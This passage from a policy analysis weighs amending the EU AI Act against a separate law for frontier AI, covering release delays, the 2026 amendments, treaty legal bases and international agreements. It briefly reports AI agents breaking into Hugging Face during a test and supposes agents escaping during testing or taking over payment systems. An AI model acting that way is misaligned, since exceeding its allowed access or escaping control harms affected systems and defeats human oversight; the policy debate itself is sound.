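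CEPS thinks the EU mainly lacks the means to use these rules. It wants the AI Office to test models' hacking capabilities itself instead of relying on what developers declare. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to spend weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos.

CEPS published its argument on 17 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It was worried that dangerous hacking skills would spread to the public, and rules that apply from release are a sensible way to deal with that. But the break-in happened during a test, and the Act partly exempts tests before release. The argument is therefore much stronger for weapons misuse than for loss of control. One of CEPS's own proposals, legal duties for the platforms that distribute model files, would probably need new legislation too.

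The Act's reach abroad is also weaker in practice than on paper. CEPS counts investigations of DeepSeek in 13 jurisdictions, yet anyone could still download its model's weights. A separate European law would have the same problem because people can copy the weights freely, so this weakness is no reason to prefer one.

Another advantage of the Act is that officials can update parts of it without a new statute. The Commission can change the computation threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII by "delegated act", a measure that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The AI Office can also arrange a revision of the Code. Other repairs need more than that:

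| Repair | Who could make it | Must lawmakers reopen the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower the 10^25 threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No |
| Add a dangerous model below the threshold | The Commission, by designating it | No, if the model counts as general-purpose |
| Set a reporting deadline for near misses | The drafters of a revised Code, for signatories only | No |
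| Set one limit on biological uplift for all developers | Parliament and the Council | Yes |
| Cover tests before release | Parliament and the Council | Yes |
| Let officials enter a developer's offices | Parliament and the Council | Yes |
| Supervise a defence ministry's own AI | National governments | Amending the Act would not be enough |

Extending the law to cover tests and giving inspectors access would do the most against loss of control, and both require amending the law. The current text is more useful against weapons misuse, although a binding limit on biological uplift would also require an amendment.

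Speed also favours building on the Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and enforcement against frontier developers began more than five years later, in August 2026. If a new law took as long and training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given dangerous capability would fall almost 8,000-fold in the first five years. The 2026 amendments to the Act took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. But they mostly postponed existing rules, and lawmakers would probably need longer to agree on new duties.

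### Do European rules keep models out?

A law that applies to foreign companies also gives them a reason to stay out of the EU market. Companies often blame EU rules when their products arrive late in Europe, and Euronews (2026) lists the AI Act among the laws they cite.

The best evidence on this comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and the most likely reason, judged from public sources.

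The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Europeans had to wait for the top-ranked model only once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late. European developers could still use it through Anthropic's API from the start.

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release, a total that seems to count the EU and UK cases separately. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power. The main regulatory obstacle was data-protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release.

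GovAI explains the EU's higher figure by the way regulators handled data-protection law, rather than by the AI Act, which has no UK equivalent. The UK and the EU have broadly similar data-protection laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If that is right, legal uncertainty can keep models out of Europe just as strict duties can. Leaving the Act's scope unclear for internal models might then do Europe more harm than a clear rule would.

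The finding about the AI Act is limited because the general-purpose duties applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned enforcement might create barriers later. The researchers also had to rely on companies' public statements, and a company with an unfinished product may prefer to blame a regulator.

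Still, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the first five months of 2026, when the duties already applied. GovAI suggests that US national-security policy may now be the greater obstacle, since American export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. The study therefore weakens the case for scrapping the frontier duties, but it does not help much in choosing between an amended Act and a separate law. This is because nobody has tested how companies would respond to much stricter rules of either kind, and a law that required approval before release would delay models by design.

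### What happened when lawmakers reopened the Act

To amend the Act, the EU has to send it back to Parliament and the Council, where opponents can propose changes too. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil-society groups in September and October 2025. The civil-society groups warned against diluting or reopening the Act. Interviews like these can't establish whether such fears are justified.

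In a submission to the Commission on 14 October 2025, Meta (2025) asked the EU to pause the AI Act and to "Remove the GPAIM Regime", meaning the whole chapter on general-purpose AI models. It wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying technology. It also wrote that the fears of systemic risk behind the chapter had not materialised, an argument that looks much weaker after the summer of 2026.

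Like Meta, the German digital-industry association Bitkom thought that the computation threshold would quickly become outdated, but it wanted to amend the chapter that Meta wanted to abolish. Its *AI Act Simplification* (2025) called for regular revision of the systemic-risk thresholds and, in the long term, for an assessment based on what models can do.

Lawmakers did not do what Meta asked. The final amendments, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules but not the frontier duties. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) even lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes.

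The first reopening did not weaken the frontier duties, but it was an easy test. The Commission had proposed the amendments mainly because the high-risk rules were not ready, and the negotiators had to finish before those rules took effect in August. An amendment on testing before release would put the frontier duties up for negotiation, and a sympathetic government could then trade one duty against another.

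The politics have also changed since the spring. In September, the Commission's president called in her State of the Union address for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other countries. But the Commission remained hesitant about tighter regulation. The New York Times report that Uuk summarises links this hesitation to the possible economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries do not follow.

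A bad amendment could remove duties that the AI Act already imposes. This risk is the best reason to use the Commission's existing powers before asking for an amendment. It also somewhat favours a separate law, because a failed proposal would leave the AI Act as it is. But companies would lobby over a new law too, as they did over the American state laws, and governments might demand weaker AI Act duties in return for supporting it.

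### Would a new law escape the market?

The main argument for a separate law is that release is the wrong trigger for legal obligations. This is largely right for loss of control, since an agent can escape during testing, before release. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* calls the current Act a good start, but argues that Mythos, which Anthropic decided not to release publicly, shows the need for stronger rules and international standards.

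However, lawmakers could fix a bad trigger by amending the Act. A separate law is necessary only if they refuse or if the Act's legal basis does not allow the change.

The legal basis could be challenged. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive against tobacco advertising that rested on the power to harmonise the internal market. The court found that banning advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade. A developer could argue that rules for a model it never intends to sell also have nothing to do with the market. The EU would probably win, because the Machinery Regulation already covers presses that firms build for their own use, and because internal agents help write the code of models that companies sell. But this defence weakens as duties become less closely tied to a product.

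A new EU law could rest on a different treaty power. The directive on chemical plants uses the power to protect the environment, which includes protecting human health. That might suit a model that could help release a nerve agent or a pathogen, but it would be a strained basis for regulating an AI agent that takes over payment systems. The treaties also contain a general clause for cases where the EU has a goal but no specific power to pursue it. All 27 governments in the Council would have to agree to use that clause.

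Internal-market law cannot cover defence, which is another argument made for a separate law. But the treaties would limit a new EU law in the same way, so the argument supports national laws or an international treaty instead.

Even treaties often exclude national defence. The first binding treaty on AI does so. It was opened for signature in 2024 by the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Governments can accept stricter terms, as they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires them to declare and destroy their own stocks under international inspection. Similar inspections would be harder for AI, because copies of a model are far harder to count than stocks of nerve agent.

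### Tied to unpopular rules

The duties for frontier AI are in the same law as rules that many companies and governments dislike. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm gives the example of a maths teacher who builds a small tool that sets weekly quizzes and matches homework to each pupil's level. Grimm built a version in 20 minutes. Under the high-risk rules, the teacher would probably need a risk-management system, data controls and an entry in an EU database. A teacher at a public school would probably also need a fundamental rights impact assessment.

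Grimm thinks the systemic-risk rules are worth keeping because they cover only the most powerful models and address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But Grimm expects that if the high-risk rules stop Europeans from using AI, frustration will grow until politicians cut the good parts of the Act along with the bad.

So far, the 2026 amendments are evidence against this prediction. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that companies and member states had raised serious concerns about the pace of implementation. Lawmakers responded by postponing the rules that caused the complaints, but they left the frontier duties unchanged.

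The dispute is likely to return, though. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and calls the amendments more cosmetic than real, because they delayed the rules without solving the problem. The first postponed rules apply from December 2027. If the standards are late again, or companies find the rules as burdensome as Raposo does, the Commission may have to reopen the Act.

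Grimm's argument favours separating the frontier duties from the high-risk rules, which does not require a new kind of law. Lawmakers could cut back the high-risk rules, as Grimm advises. They could also move the general-purpose chapter into its own regulation without changing its duties. That would protect the chapter from a backlash against the rules for homework software, but it would also make the frontier duties easier to repeal. A government could remove them without touching the bans on social scoring or the rules on hiring software, which have many defenders of their own.

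### What other countries could use

Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the AI Act will become the global model that EU policymakers hoped for, like the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not reward other countries for passing similar laws. Under the GDPR, the EU normally restricts transfers of Europeans' data to countries whose laws do not protect it adequately.

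The GDPR could also draw on national laws that went back to the 1970s and on an EU directive from the 1990s. The EU drafted the AI Act in three years, and no earlier directive had built support for it. Kaminski and Selbst conclude that the Act is "not well-designed to be exported" and warn that lawmakers could still gut it within the EU through weak standards, poor implementation or amendments.

The Elcano Royal Institute reaches the same conclusion because the Act relies on other EU laws that foreign governments will probably not adopt. Elcano found that India takes inspiration from parts of the Act, while some South African civil-society groups warn against copying European digital rules uncritically.

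Elcano recommends filling the Act's gaps during the periodic reviews that Article 112 requires, rather than replacing the Act. It also wants the EU to admit to its partners that the Act is not a ready-made blueprint. One of its suggestions is to add uses to the high-risk list, which the Commission can do quickly by delegated act. This would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because people who want to grow a pathogen will not register an AI system for that purpose.

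These criticisms are good reasons for other countries not to copy the whole Act, but they hardly affect whether Europe should keep it. They also apply less to the general-purpose chapter, because developers can comply with it without harmonised standards (Kaminski and Selbst's main worry) and because most countries already have laws against biological and chemical weapons. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU Act and other approaches, describes a growing consensus on frontier AI, though governments still disagree about key definitions and scope.

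A copy of the chapter would work better in a large market than in a small one. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion earns $30 million of it in a small country that has adopted the EU's maximum fine of 3%. The fine could reach $600 million, or 20 years of the developer's revenue there, so the company might leave. If it earns $4 billion in the EU, it has much more reason to stay and comply there. The small country might do better to ask for the Model Report that the developer already sends to the AI Office, which would cost the company almost nothing.

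Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so an American version of the chapter could cover their laboratories directly, including the models they don't release. Its drafters could also fix the European text's known weaknesses, for instance by stating that the duties cover internal use and tests. This would be much easier than amending a law that 27 governments have agreed on.

### What each choice assumes

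Leaving the Act's text alone means relying on the Commission to lower thresholds, designate dangerous models and test developers' claims, though it has so far sent only requests for information. It also means relying on the EU's courts to accept a broad reading of the rules on internal use. This position makes the most sense for someone who thinks weapons misuse is the more urgent danger and the next two or three years matter most.

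An amendment is the better choice for someone whose main concern is loss of control and who believes the summer's incidents have changed enough votes. The Commission could help by proposing a short text limited to tests and internal use, because a broad revision would invite Meta and others to try again. Anyone who supports an amendment must also accept a real chance that the EU will end up with weaker duties than it has now.

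A separate European law would be preferable only if several conditions held, and it is hard to be confident of them all at once. The AI Act's market basis would have to be unable to support the necessary duties even after amendment, and another treaty power would have to be able to support them. The new law would also have to avoid being weakened by the kind of bargaining that weakened the American state laws, and be in place before much smaller companies could build equally dangerous models. The AI Act's duties would need to stay in force in the meantime.

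The case for a separate law is stronger outside the EU, because most countries have no comparable duties to put at risk. It is strongest for an international agreement, because only governments acting together could cover defence and prevent a developer from moving its riskiest work abroad. Uuk reports that Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU renewed its push for a global pact in November, hoping that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would make one easier to reach. But President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", and an agreement that did not bind the United States would not cover most of the laboratories it was meant to govern.
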